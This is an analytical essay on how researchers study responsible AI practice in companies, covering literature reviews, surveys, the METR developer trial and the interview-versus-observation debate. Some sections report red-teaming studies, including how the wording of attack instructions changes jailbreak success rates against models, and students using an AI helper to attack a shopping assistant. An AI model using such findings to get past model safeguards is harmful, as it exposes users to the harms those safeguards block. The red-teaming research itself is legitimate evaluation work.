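Passi worked at one company, and Nahar and colleagues sat in on meetings at another. Fieldwork like theirs can show how a concern gets lost inside an organisation, but two organisations are too few to show how common that is or whether it happens less often than it used to. To find that out, researchers have to ask many people the same questions, interview the same people again, or combine the results of many studies.

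### How the largest review was made

In August 2026 Deng and colleagues published a review of 161 studies of responsible AI work in industry, dated from 2019 to August 2025. They began with 45 papers they already knew, then searched four computer science databases for abstracts that combined method words, such as "interview" or "survey", with subject words, such as "fairness", "harm" or "red team". Databases from other disciplines returned too many results to read, so the researchers looked at the first 300 for each query, noted which journals the relevant papers came from, and searched those journals separately. Finally they followed citations to and from every paper they had found until nothing new turned up.

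Studies qualified only if they were peer-reviewed and collected evidence from people who work on AI in industry. That ruled out studies that involved only academics or public sector developers, and papers that only tested an algorithm. It also ruled out company reports and evaluators' reviews, which supply most of the evidence about frontier AI companies. Two of the nine researchers annotated the papers and sorted the findings into themes, and the other seven tested the themes on a handful of papers. They read everything without generative AI.

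All nine reviewers had published studies that met their own criteria, so they know this literature well but were partly reviewing their own work. Five of them work at Microsoft Research, which is part of the kind of company they were studying.

Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, with 201 respondents on average, and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks them questions as they do it, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review therefore mostly summarises what practitioners say they do. If they tend to describe their work too favourably or too gloomily, combining the studies will not correct the error.

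Some of the review's minor statistics are unreliable. It puts the share of studies with participants from the United States at about 80% in one place and 38% in another, so neither figure is safe to quote. It also reports that interview studies had between 12 and 55 participants, with a mean of 27 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25.79. With that range and mean, the standard deviation cannot exceed about 20.5. These errors do not undermine the review's themes, which are based on the papers' findings, not participant numbers.

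### What has changed and what has not

Deng and colleagues describe three improvements, the first of which is greater awareness. In studies from 2019 to 2022, researchers often met developers who had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their own work, and a few who believed their work raised no such issues. Participants in later studies could usually explain why these issues mattered, even when they were not responsible for them.

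Companies have also made the work more formal. In early studies, people came across bias by chance or began checking for it after "water cooler conversations". Since 2023, researchers have found engineers, designers and policy analysts in dedicated posts, and teams with a set procedure for testing fairness. Some practitioners' performance targets include documentation.

Practitioners also use more tools than they once did. Before 2022, researchers often had to introduce participants to fairness toolkits they had never heard of. More recent participants were already using such toolkits and adapting them to their own products. Checklists were rarely part of anyone's routine when Madaio and colleagues ran their workshops, but in their later study, data scientists and product managers were rewriting checklist items to suit their projects.

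Yet Deng and colleagues found the old complaints in papers from every part of the period. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. More than 120 also report that practitioners, including those assigned to the work, lack the expertise or training to do it well. Over 100 describe policies and tools as too abstract to apply to a real product. Deng and colleagues add that start-ups struggle more than large companies to find the time and money.

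The improvements and the complaints can both be real. A company can appoint its first fairness specialist and still give her only two days to work before a launch. Tools can also spread faster than the knowledge of how to use them. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. In a survey that measured only toolkit use, their answers would have looked like progress.

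Another review, *Responsible AI Practices* (2025), points to the same mismatch. It sorts both the barriers to this work and the proposed remedies into four zones of a framework for changing systems. The barriers appeared in all four zones, while the technical remedies appeared in only some. This gives some support to the view that software alone will not solve an organisational problem, but the two reviews cover overlapping literature, so their findings are not independent.

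The figure of 120 is three quarters of the papers, not of companies or practitioners. A paper counts once whether one interviewee complained about deadlines or all of them did. Researchers who have read the earlier studies also know to ask about deadlines, and a paper that doesn't mention them may have been about something else. Still, researchers have heard this complaint from people in many jobs and companies over six years, so it is very unlikely to be confined to a few badly run firms.

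The evidence for the trends is weaker than the evidence for the complaints. Deng and colleagues support the trends with lists of examples, but do not report what share of each year's papers had participants who knew about fairness or used a toolkit. Of the 161 papers, 54 appeared before 2023 and 107 from 2023 on, so one would expect about twice as many later examples of almost anything, even if nothing had changed.

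Some of the review's examples also fit its claims poorly. The review cites five studies for the claim that many teams now look for bias while they are still deciding what to build. In one of them, Inie and colleagues interviewed people who attacked chatbots, mostly in their own time and often for fun. Those interviews probably reveal little about how product teams begin a project.

### Asking the same people again

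Researchers can detect change by interviewing the same people again. *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) draws on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, the second round went back to 26 practitioners from the first. These practitioners, whether they had a lot of experience in responsible AI or little, thought that AI ethics had come to be treated as an important issue. The 43 interviews in 2023 may also have included new people, unless many of the 26 were interviewed more than once.

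This is better evidence than a comparison of two unrelated samples, because the difference can't come from the second group having been keener from the start. But it is evidence only of a perceived change. Someone who says in 2023 that people care more than they used to is relying on memory and recent news. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, and public discussion of AI's dangers grew enormously. A stronger test would compare what each person described doing in 2020 with what they described doing in 2023. Vaast was mainly interested in how developers cope when there are good arguments for opposite courses of action.

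People also drop out between rounds of interviews, probably not at random. Rakova and colleagues mention that some of their 26 interviewees left their organisations within about a year of the interview, and that a few had described work-related stress. If people who become discouraged are harder to find three years later, a second round will consist largely of people for whom things went fairly well.

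### Asking the same questions again

In *Technical challenges and perception*, Oldfield (2023) put the questions from Holstein and colleagues' survey of 267 practitioners to new respondents to see what had improved. Oldfield advertised the survey to more than 2,000 people and approached over 100 directly, and 21 responded.

Oldfield reports that 45% of respondents said they prioritised fairness in their work, a larger share than in the original survey. With about 20 answers, 45% is nine people. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 26% to 66%, so the size of any rise is very uncertain. The two surveys also reached different people. Half of Oldfield's respondents worked at firms with fewer than 250 employees, whereas many of the original respondents worked at very large companies. People who answer a call for volunteers on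 this subject are also likely to care about it.

Other results had barely changed or had worsened. About 30% of respondents had a measure for monitoring fairness, much as before, and the share who considered fairness when collecting data had fallen. More respondents had found fairness problems in their products. Oldfield took this as a sign of little progress, but it could equally mean that more teams were looking for problems.

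Deng and colleagues cite this survey as evidence of growing awareness, quoting its remark about "a general move within the practitioner community to prioritize fairness". Oldfield writes only that the result "could indicate" such a move, points out that respondents were largely trying to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, and concludes that "very little has changed in the macro-view". Deng and colleagues also date the survey to 2024, when the paper appeared in a journal issue. Oldfield submitted it in September 2022, so the answers were collected before then and are not evidence about the years in which Deng and colleagues find most of the improvement.

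Oldfield ran a second survey at around the same time, on how people perceive AI. Several practitioners had refused to take the first survey because they thought their employers would disapprove, but they were happy to take the second, which included some of the same questions. Among its respondents who worked on AI products, 84% said they considered fairness during development, and Oldfield describes the answers on fairness as more positive than those in the first survey. Respondents were also more willing to admit that their firms skipped basic checks on their models. Because the surveys ran so close together, the differences must have come from who answered and what they thought the survey was for, though the more positive answers on fairness would probably have been taken for progress if the surveys had been three years apart.

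### How a change of sample can look like progress

Researchers' recruitment methods have changed along with the industry. In their 2018 study, Holstein and colleagues counted anyone on a team that built machine learning products as a practitioner. For *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (2023), researchers recruited only people who had already worked on fairness. That was sensible because they were studying how people in different jobs cooperate on it, but it guaranteed that everyone in the sample was already aware of fairness.

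Suppose one developer in ten understood fairness testing in both 2019 and 2024. A researcher who interviewed 20 ordinary developers in 2019 would have met about two who understood it. By 2024, companies had given some of the developers who understood it "responsible AI" job titles, so another researcher could find 20 of them on LinkedIn and hear 20 well-informed accounts. The new job titles would be a real change, but the other nine tenths of developers would know no more than before.

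People who quit a survey partway through can skew its results. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) included an anonymous questionnaire. Seventy-one people started it, 56 finished at least one section and only 21 finished it all. The researchers suspect that some quit because they knew little about fairness, and others because the last section asked about their workplace culture. People who finish such a survey are likely to be better informed than those who quit, and perhaps on better terms with their employers.

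What people say can change faster than what they do. Deng and colleagues found that many practitioners in the United States and Britain first learned about responsible AI when their company announced a policy on it, while Europeans often learned about it through privacy law. Someone who has had the training knows that fairness is supposed to matter and can say so to an interviewer. In 2019 the same person might have said that fairness had nothing to do with the job. Not everyone now says that it matters, though. When Nahar and colleagues asked a data scientist in 2023 whether a project raised any possible concerns, the data scientist immediately said no.

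For these reasons, the evidence that companies have created formal roles and procedures is stronger than the evidence that their staff care more. An interviewee who holds a dedicated post is unlikely to be mistaken about whether it exists. But the complaints about low priority suggest that these posts often give their holders very little influence.

### What practitioners value and what the public values

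Surveys can also compare practitioners with other groups. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked the same questions of 175 AI practitioners, 743 people chosen to match the US population, and 755 crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay.

Respondents first picked the five most important of 12 values, such as privacy, safety and fairness. Then they read about four systems and rated how much certain values mattered in each. Two could seriously affect someone's life, one by predicting disease and the other by predicting whether a loan applicant would repay. Of the other two, one chose advertisements and the other recommended films. Finally, respondents had to choose between conflicting values. For example, collecting more sensitive data might make a system's predictions more accurate, and respondents decided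 whether accuracy or privacy should come first. Before the survey, the researchers tested the wording on several hundred people and replaced "non-maleficence" with "safety" because few people understood it.

On average, practitioners rated these values as less important than the other groups did, but they prioritised fairness more often than the general public, who put more emphasis on safety, privacy and system performance. Women and Black respondents rated the values as more important than other respondents did. Respondents with liberal political views were more likely than others to put fairness first, but those who had experienced discrimination were not.

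Practitioners may have given low ratings because they know from experience what each value requires them to give up and are slower to call everything extremely important, not necessarily because they care less. Women and Black people are also under-represented among practitioners, so part of the difference may come from who gets hired rather than what people learn on the job. And respondents give up nothing by choosing privacy over accuracy in a questionnaire. The survey does show that developers who rely on their own sense of what matters may misjudge what their users want. Jakesch and colleagues add that opinion research can inform an ethical decision but can't replace the reasoning behind it.

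Deng and colleagues compared this survey with three others that asked practitioners to rank such values. Privacy ranked highest in all four, which they attribute to privacy law. Fairness and transparency ranked fairly high in the surveys from 2022 and 2023, and lower in those from 2024 and 2025. Deng and colleagues sensibly attribute this difference to who took part and where, rather than to practitioners losing interest in fairness. The same caution applies to the rise in awareness, which they infer largely from studies of different people in different places.

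### Who is missing from the studies

Most of the 161 studies are about predictive systems, such as credit models, rather than generative AI. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether findings about documentation or accountability apply to companies that train large models or build on other companies' models. They also call for studies of frontier companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Some research since their cut-off date has begun to address these gaps, including Lee and colleagues' interviews with developers of AI agents and METR's work inside Anthropic. But generative AI does not yet have the long record of research that makes the older complaints convincing.

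Only nine of the papers reviewed by Deng and colleagues included participants from Asia. They conclude from several of these that technically trained practitioners there often play down responsible AI. One of their sources, by Di Di, compares technology workers in China and the United States. The Americans worried that large-scale data analysis would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while the Chinese workers hoped it would narrow income gaps between regions. Deng and colleagues treat the Chinese answers as a sign of low awareness, but wanting to narrow those gaps is also a concern for fairness, even if the workers mean something different by it. Nine papers are too few to support conclusions about all of Asia, and the low awareness attributed to the Chinese workers may reflect how the review defines awareness as much as what the workers think.

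Researchers have mostly talked to engineers, designers and responsible AI staff, and much less to senior executives, lawyers, compliance officers and the people who buy AI systems. Exceptions include a survey by Jacques Bughin of more than 1,000 top executives in the United States and Europe, who reported that their companies struggled to put responsible AI guidelines into practice. But such a survey can't show why a particular launch went ahead. Staff in many studies say that leaders set the dates and withheld the money, or that lawyers told them not to collect data on ethnicity. Few researchers have asked the leaders and lawyers for their reasons, which their staff may never have heard.

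## Checking accounts against records, measurements and trials

To find a mistake that most practitioners share, researchers need to check practitioners' accounts against other evidence, such as a measured time, a published document or an experimental result. Few studies include such evidence, and the clearest example is about speed rather than safety.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

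*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 programmers, run by METR, the evaluation group that reviewed Anthropic's staff survey. The programmers all worked regularly on large open-source projects and had spent an average of five years on their project. Each listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI for that task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and used the AI tools of early 2025 when AI was allowed.

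Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts also expected savings. Economists predicted 39%, and machine learning specialists predicted 38%.

The developers recorded these times themselves, so the trial did not test whether they reported them accurately. They misjudged how long the same task would have taken under the other condition, which no one can observe. Random assignment makes it possible to estimate the difference between conditions by comparing the average times of two similar groups of tasks.

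The slowdown may not apply to other programmers, because these developers knew their code unusually well and their projects had strict standards. In August, METR (2025) wrote that the finding that people estimate AI's effect poorly was much more robust than the slowdown. It began a second experiment the same month, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results alongside those of the first trial.

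| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the original 16, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result shows a clear gain. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that its figures understate the effect. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken, which had been the simplest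 measurement in the first trial.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave a median of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The two answers differ because AI can greatly speed up minor tasks. For example, a researcher might use it to build an interactive data display that the project hardly needs and that would have taken far longer without AI.

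METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards thinking that knowing about the first trial made their estimates more accurate, though they may have overcorrected or do different work. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

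The first trial is the only study METR knows of that compared survey answers with field-experiment results for the same people and the same measure. Two literature reviews are consistent with its results. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) found that positive effects of AI coding assistants are most common where researchers measured people's perceptions, while objective measures give more neutral and negative results. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports a gap of about 70 percentage points between the highest gains, which developers or vendors reported themselves, and the lowest independently measured effects. Because those figures come from different people, tools and tasks, the gap does not show how inaccurate any self-report was.

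### What the error implies about safety work

Many statements in interviews about safety describe the speaker's own experience or work rather than estimate an effect. The red teamer in China who said his boss wanted the defenders to win was describing a conversation he had taken part in. An engineer who says the team had no data on applicants' ethnicity is describing something he or she would normally know. The trial gives little reason to doubt either account.

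This evidence gives more reason to doubt claims about how much difference something made. An interviewee might say that a checklist made a product fairer, or that the team would have caught a flaw if it had had another week. Both claims, like the developers' estimates, compare what happened with something that did not happen. METR raised the same doubt about Anthropic's survey of 16 staff.

Safety staff may be less able than the programmers to judge their own work. A programmer usually finds out within hours whether code works, but someone who reviews a hiring tool may never learn whether the review prevented a wrongful rejection. Safety staff may also make a different kind of mistake, since the programmers overrated a tool they expected to help, whereas a reviewer who missed a problem has a motive to blame the deadline. These are only analogies, because the trial did not involve safety work.

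### Tools that practitioners think they understand

Interpretability tools chart which information most influences a model's predictions. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists could use these tools to spot common problems. They gave each of 11 data scientists at a large technology company data from the 1994 US census, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and one of two interpretability tools.

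The researchers had tampered with the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. The charts then showed a spike at 38, which made being that age look like a great advantage. Only four of the 11 participants showed suspicion or confusion about it. One remarked on the spike but accepted it, saying "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

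Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, but this overstates how many they found on their own. The researchers asked fairly directly about two of the six, such as whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and most participants answered those questions well. The other four problems were in the data, and participants noticed them 11 times out of a possible 44. Yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

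In a follow-up survey of 197 people, about half saw charts with scrambled labels, so that the least important information appeared to matter most. They were less confident that the model was reasonable than people who saw the correct charts, but no less willing to deploy it and no more likely to voice suspicion. Across both groups, only 18.3% gave the model a low rating for readiness. More experienced data scientists were less easily misled.

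Participants might do better at work, where they know the data and can consult colleagues. Those in the survey also could not explore the data themselves. Still, if an interviewer had asked the original 11 participants whether they understood the charts, most would have said yes.

For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, researchers watched another 11 practitioners, all of whom had faced fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Each built a model to decide which pupils at Portuguese secondary schools needed extra tutoring. They then tried two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and AIF360, while thinking aloud.

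Nine assumed that a pupil's sex was sensitive information, and seven of these tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring it. This often fails because the model can infer a pupil's sex from other details. None of the seven considered this. Any of them could truthfully have told an interviewer that they had removed the pupil's sex to make the model fair, and an interviewer who knew little about statistics might have recorded this as good practice.

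The toolkits also changed the problem people were trying to solve. Seven participants had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five switched to a yes-or-no prediction because the toolkits supported it better. A pupil who narrowly misses the pass mark and one who is far behind can then get the same prediction, although the second may need tutoring more. At the company where Passi worked, missing credit data had changed the loan project in a similar way.

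Most participants also copied code from the toolkits' examples. They had only about an hour, but several said they would hurry at work too. Of the 24 people who answered a related question in the accompanying survey, 14 said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem. So when practitioners say they use a toolkit, it is worth asking them to show what they did with it.

### What developers of AI agents publish

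Published documents provide another check. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what developers had disclosed about 30 prominent AI agents by the end of 2025. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in documentation, websites, papers and demonstrations. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

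Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23. Developers of nine agents published scores on capability tests, which are more useful than safety results for selling a product.

The 25 agents may still have been tested. The index marks a field "None found" when the researchers found no public information, and "None" only when they confirmed that something did not exist. A company may keep its results private because they would help an attacker or embarrass the company. Its staff may also have tested the agent informally without producing a publishable record, as many of the product teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed might have done.

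Most of the agents also run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, whose developer may have published its own safety tests. The index leaves these tests out because it covers only information about the agent itself. This rule is sensible because an agent's tools and permissions create dangers that a test of the model alone can miss. But an agent with no published tests of its own may still run on a heavily tested model.

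Outsiders face the same difficulty with New York employers that posted no hiring audit. They also cannot assume that the agent developers ran good tests in private. The index is strong evidence about disclosure, and it shows that outsiders could check little of what a developer says in an interview. Few of these products have public documents that would confirm an engineer's claim that her agent had passed thorough safety tests.

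### How instructions change what red teamers find

A published red-teaming result can mislead readers who don't know what the testers were looking for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. One exercise just asked people to make the AI behave badly, while some automated methods used prompts of more than 500 words.

The researchers then ran an experiment in which AI agents did the testing. They took five real sets of instructions, from organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For example, one version mentioned physical harm in general, another mentioned loss of life, and a third mentioned loss of life with an emphasis on instructions for making the poison ricin. The same model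 followed each version when attacking five models, and another model judged whether the attacks had worked. About 20,800 attempts were usable.

Instructions with worked examples led to successful attacks 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined the harm led to successful attacks less often than those that did not (15.1% against 18.7%). The success rate was 18.0% for short instructions, 14.9% for medium-length ones and 19.2% for long ones.

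The level of detail in the instructions made little difference overall, with success rates between 16.1% and 18.3%, but it mattered much more for some models. Against the most heavily guarded of the five models, attacks involving physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with general instructions and only 5.3% with the most specific ones. Two teams could therefore both truthfully say they had tested this model for physical harm and still disagree widely about how safe it was.

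The evidence is strongest for the effects of the kind of harm and the level of detail, because the researchers chose and varied these themselves. The examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions, so some other feature of those sets might explain their apparent effect, and this is hard to rule out with only five sets.

None of the testers were people, and people may respond differently. The researchers suggest that a formal definition of harm may trigger a model's refusals, whereas a human tester is unlikely to refuse to work after reading one. But a manager's instruction may influence people more strongly, as when a manager steered one red team in China away from documented weaknesses. An interviewer who asks a red teamer about results should also ask to see the instructions.

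### Whether tools based on interviews work

Even when practitioners describe a problem accurately, a tool that researchers build to solve it can fail. A common complaint is that teams think about harm too late. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that alerts users to possible harms while they are still writing the prompt for a new application. For a translation app, for instance, the tool displays a warning symbol next to the prompt. Clicking the symbol brings up relevant news articles, along with possible uses and harms suggested by a language model. The user can then explore who might be affected and how.

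The tool is better timed than a review after launch, but its immediate purpose is to help people imagine harms. Someone could use it to think of a serious harm and still release the application unchanged.

Practitioners who had tried to involve users in audits also complained that they did not know how to guide those users. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) watched 11 users look for bias in an image generator and interviewed seven practitioners about what they needed. Practitioners wanted users' help largely because of their different experiences, but most of the users did not draw on their own lives until someone told them to. The researchers built a system that lets users compare images side by side, see what others have found, write structured reports and discuss them.

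Forty-five users tried the system for three weeks, and ten practitioners then assessed it and the resulting reports. The researchers say the system helped users notice harms they might have overlooked. The practitioners found the reports useful and could imagine using the system in their work, though that doesn't mean they would use it. The researchers evaluated the whole system at once, so the results do not show how much any one feature helped.

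Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, ran a more demanding test of a related system. They asked 71 students, most of whom had never done red teaming, to find failures in an AI shopping assistant. Each student spent 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with a second AI that suggested attacks, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports. About half had the AI help first.

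| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful attempts in total | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Attack strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Types of failure covered per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Attempts rated high or critical in severity | 35 of 248 | 133 of 310 |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The rise in the success rate has an effect size of 0.67, where 0 means no consistent difference and 1 would mean that every student whose success rate changed did better with AI. Thirty students did better with AI and six did worse. The effect size excludes the other 35, about half the group, who found nothing under either condition. The small increase in types of failure could be due to chance.

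A larger problem is that the students judged their own success. An AI detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted attempts, and the students chose the same category of failure as the detector in 96% of those cases. They counted only 51 attempts as successful, so they did not accept every flag. But they rated 133 attempts as high or critical in severity, so it is unclear what they meant by success or severity.

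Even the attacks that students wrote themselves succeeded more often when AI help was available, 12.9% of the time instead of 4.4%. The students may have learned from the AI's suggestions, as some of them said. They may also have become more inclined to see failures because the detector kept reporting them. Park and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help.

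The reports raise a similar doubt. Students submitted 150 of the 160 AI-written drafts unchanged, and one admitted, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". A manager could easily mistake the longer reports for more careful work. The shopping assistant and the AI helpers also ran on the same family of models, so they may have shared some blind spots. Practitioners interviewed by the researchers raised this as a general danger.

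The trial measured how many failures people found, not whether anyone fixed them or whether customers were harmed less. The test of sticky stories likewise counted the harms people listed, and WeAudit's evaluation relied largely on users' and practitioners' views of the system. Controlled experiments remain rare in this field.

The harm that safety work prevents is hard to measure. Serious failures may be too rare to measure in a short trial, and companies hold the records of complaints. A company may also be unwilling to leave a known fault in half its products for a comparison.

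One of the four practitioners who examined the shopping audits asked for a way to repeat a successful attack after a repair. If the attack no longer works, the repair has stopped that attack, but a customer who words the request differently might still get the same bad advice. To estimate the harm prevented, the company would also need to find out how many customers followed such advice before and after the repair.

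## How much weight interview evidence should carry

Suppose a red teamer tells an interviewer that her manager asked her to leave a serious flaw out of a report. A reader might conclude that some red teams are pressured to hide flaws, that the pressure comes from fear of missing a launch date, that it is common across the industry, and that red teams would be franker if they reported to the board. These claims concern whether a problem exists, how it arises, how common it is and what would fix it. Her account is good evidence that the pressure exists, but almost no evidence that reporting to the board would end it.

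### What an interview can establish

One accurate account is enough to show that a problem exists. An account is more convincing if the speaker was present, gives checkable details and has little to gain from inventing them. For example, the outsourced red teamer in China was describing his own conversation when he said his boss had hinted that the defenders should win. He placed it on a particular day of a particular test and had no obvious reason to make it up.

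Interviews also help researchers work out how a problem arises, but only up to a point. The red teamer in the invented case knows what her manager asked for and what she did next, but not why he asked. He may have been worried about the launch, or a lawyer may have told him that another team was already handling the flaw. Interviewees also can't report changes that were too gradual for anyone to notice, such as the shift from finding good car-loan customers to predicting credit scores at the company where Passi worked.

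Interviews with volunteers cannot show how common the pressure is. To measure that, a researcher needs a defined population and a way of choosing people that doesn't depend on whether they have experienced it. A survey of a random sample could give an estimate if people answered truthfully.

Practitioners can often explain why a proposed remedy would fail. For example, a team that has no data on applicants' ethnicity can tell a lawmaker that it couldn't compare ethnic groups, and the lawmaker can check this. But to say that a remedy would work, practitioners have to predict its effects, and people judge such effects badly even in their own work, as the trial with programmers showed. Interviews are therefore better for ruling out remedies than for choosing among the rest, which takes a trial or at least a comparison of results before and after the remedy is introduced.

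### Whether talk is a guide to action

Sociologists have argued over a broader objection, that what people say is a poor guide to what they do. Jerolmack and Khan (2014), in *Talk Is Cheap*, use the term "attitudinal fallacy" for inferring how people behave in a situation from what they say about it. Their oldest example dates from the 1930s, when Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. In 251 visits to hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, the couple were refused only once. Six months later LaPiere asked the same businesses whether they would accept a Chinese guest, and only one said yes.

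A more recent study found the opposite error. Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian asked employers about a hypothetical black applicant with a criminal record, and the answers implied that 61.7% would call him back. When young black men presenting themselves as ex-offenders applied for real jobs, employers called back 14.7% of the time.

Both examples compare an answer about an imagined case with behaviour in a real encounter. Most interviews with AI practitioners are about past events, so the examples cast more doubt on answers to questions like "Would you delay a launch?" than on accounts of a past launch. But Jerolmack and Khan also discuss factory workers who exaggerated how often they attended union meetings. The researcher who had observed them thought they were answering a slightly different question, largely without realising it, such as how often it was appropriate to attend. A product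 manager asked how often her team tests for bias could easily do the same. This would be harder if the interviewer asked about the most recent launch and then asked to see the test results.

People can also give a true reason that is not the whole reason. Alice Goffman spent six years with young men in Philadelphia, some of whom had arrest warrants. One of them, Mike, said he had missed an event at his son's school because the police might pick him up there. The risk was real, but he also owed the school money, and he went to a parent–teacher conference once he had paid. Critics have since disputed parts of Goffman's fieldwork, but it is plausible that people in any workplace give partial reasons like this. A reviewer who blames a missed flaw on the deadline may have been short of time and also done a poor job.

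In Lamont and Swidler (2014), *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, two sociologists who rely on interviews reply that asking only whether attitudes match behaviour is too narrow. Interviews also show how people classify things, what they imagine and what they feel. For example, an interview could reveal that a data scientist regards deleting awkward records as tidying up rather than as a decision about people, which no log would show.

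They add that an observer can miss much of what shapes people's behaviour. Two people in the same situation may act differently because one has a family who would help in an emergency and the other doesn't. In an AI company, the hidden difference might be a work visa or a confidentiality agreement. An observer who sees two engineers keep quiet in a meeting would have to ask them to find out why.

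Lamont and Swidler also point out that interviewers can plan comparisons that are hard to arrange in fieldwork. Lamont, for instance, compared French and American men with similar education and jobs. A researcher could ask safety staff at five companies the same questions, whereas Passi could do fieldwork at only one.

Researchers who use interviews admit that the method has weaknesses. People tend to tell a coherent story about their lives, which makes past events seem to lead naturally to the present. An engineer who describes a failed launch already knows how it ended, and may remember the warnings as clearer than they were. Researchers may also be drawn to explain events by the characteristics of individuals, so that a study might blame a careless manager and overlook the bonus scheme that rewarded him for speed.

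The two sides disagree less than the argument suggests. Jerolmack and Khan accept that interviews can help reconstruct past events and practices that researchers cannot observe, which include most of the work inside AI companies. Lamont and Swidler accept that interviews may be less accurate than direct observation, even on basic facts. Tavory writes in *Interviews and Inference* (2020) that some who replied to Jerolmack and Khan argued that talk is itself a kind of action. That is certainly true of responsible AI work, much of which consists of persuading colleagues such as product managers, but an interviewer hears only a later account of those conversations.

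Laws and safety processes usually depend on whether somebody ran a test and acted on the result. On that question, Jerolmack and Khan have the better argument, and a dated record should outweigh anyone's recollection unless there is reason to doubt the record. Interviews are most useful for explaining the record and for learning about things nobody recorded.

### Why saturation settles less than it seems to

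Researchers often justify the size of an interview study by reporting that they reached saturation. Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough*, tested how soon that happens. They used interviews with 60 women at high risk of HIV, 30 in Ghana and 30 in Nigeria, and coded the transcripts six at a time. The Ghanaian interviews produced 109 codes, of which 80 (73%) had appeared after six interviews and 100 (92%) after twelve. The Nigerian interviews added five more codes, only one of which was new in substance.

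Other researchers have since cited twelve interviews as enough for many kinds of study. But these women did similar work and answered the same questions in the same order, so their answers were likely to overlap. The 92% is also a share of the codes found in 30 interviews, and nobody knows how many new codes further interviews would have added. A 2022 review by Hennink and Kaiser found that studies typically reached saturation within 9 to 17 interviews, mainly when the participants were alike and the topic was narrow.

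AI practitioners vary widely, so a study that covers engineers, lawyers and red teamers at several companies resembles research across several sites, where one group of researchers needed 20 to 40 interviews to find the themes the sites shared. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (2026) describes an alternative to saturation called information power, under which a study needs fewer interviews if it has a narrow aim, well-chosen participants, an established theory and good conversations.

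Researchers may even reach saturation sooner if all the participants distort their answers in the same way. The interviews in Ghana and Nigeria were about how accurately people report their sexual behaviour and how to get more honest answers.

Braun and Clarke's more basic objection, in *To saturate or not to saturate*, is that saturation assumes themes are already in the transcripts. In the kind of analysis they practise, researchers create themes by interpreting what people say, so a new reading can always produce another theme. They think researchers often mention saturation mainly to reassure reviewers and journal editors, some of whom demand it. Another paper cites Braun and Clarke as recommending at least twelve interviews to reach saturation, though they had made no such recommendation.

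The number of interviews matters more for some findings than for others. Ren and colleagues use the term "organisational mediocracy" for companies that deal only with the worst harms. That is an interpretation, and no number of interviews would prove it right. Whether any red teamer has heard a boss ask for a lenient test is a factual question, and more interviews make it more likely that a researcher will meet someone who has.

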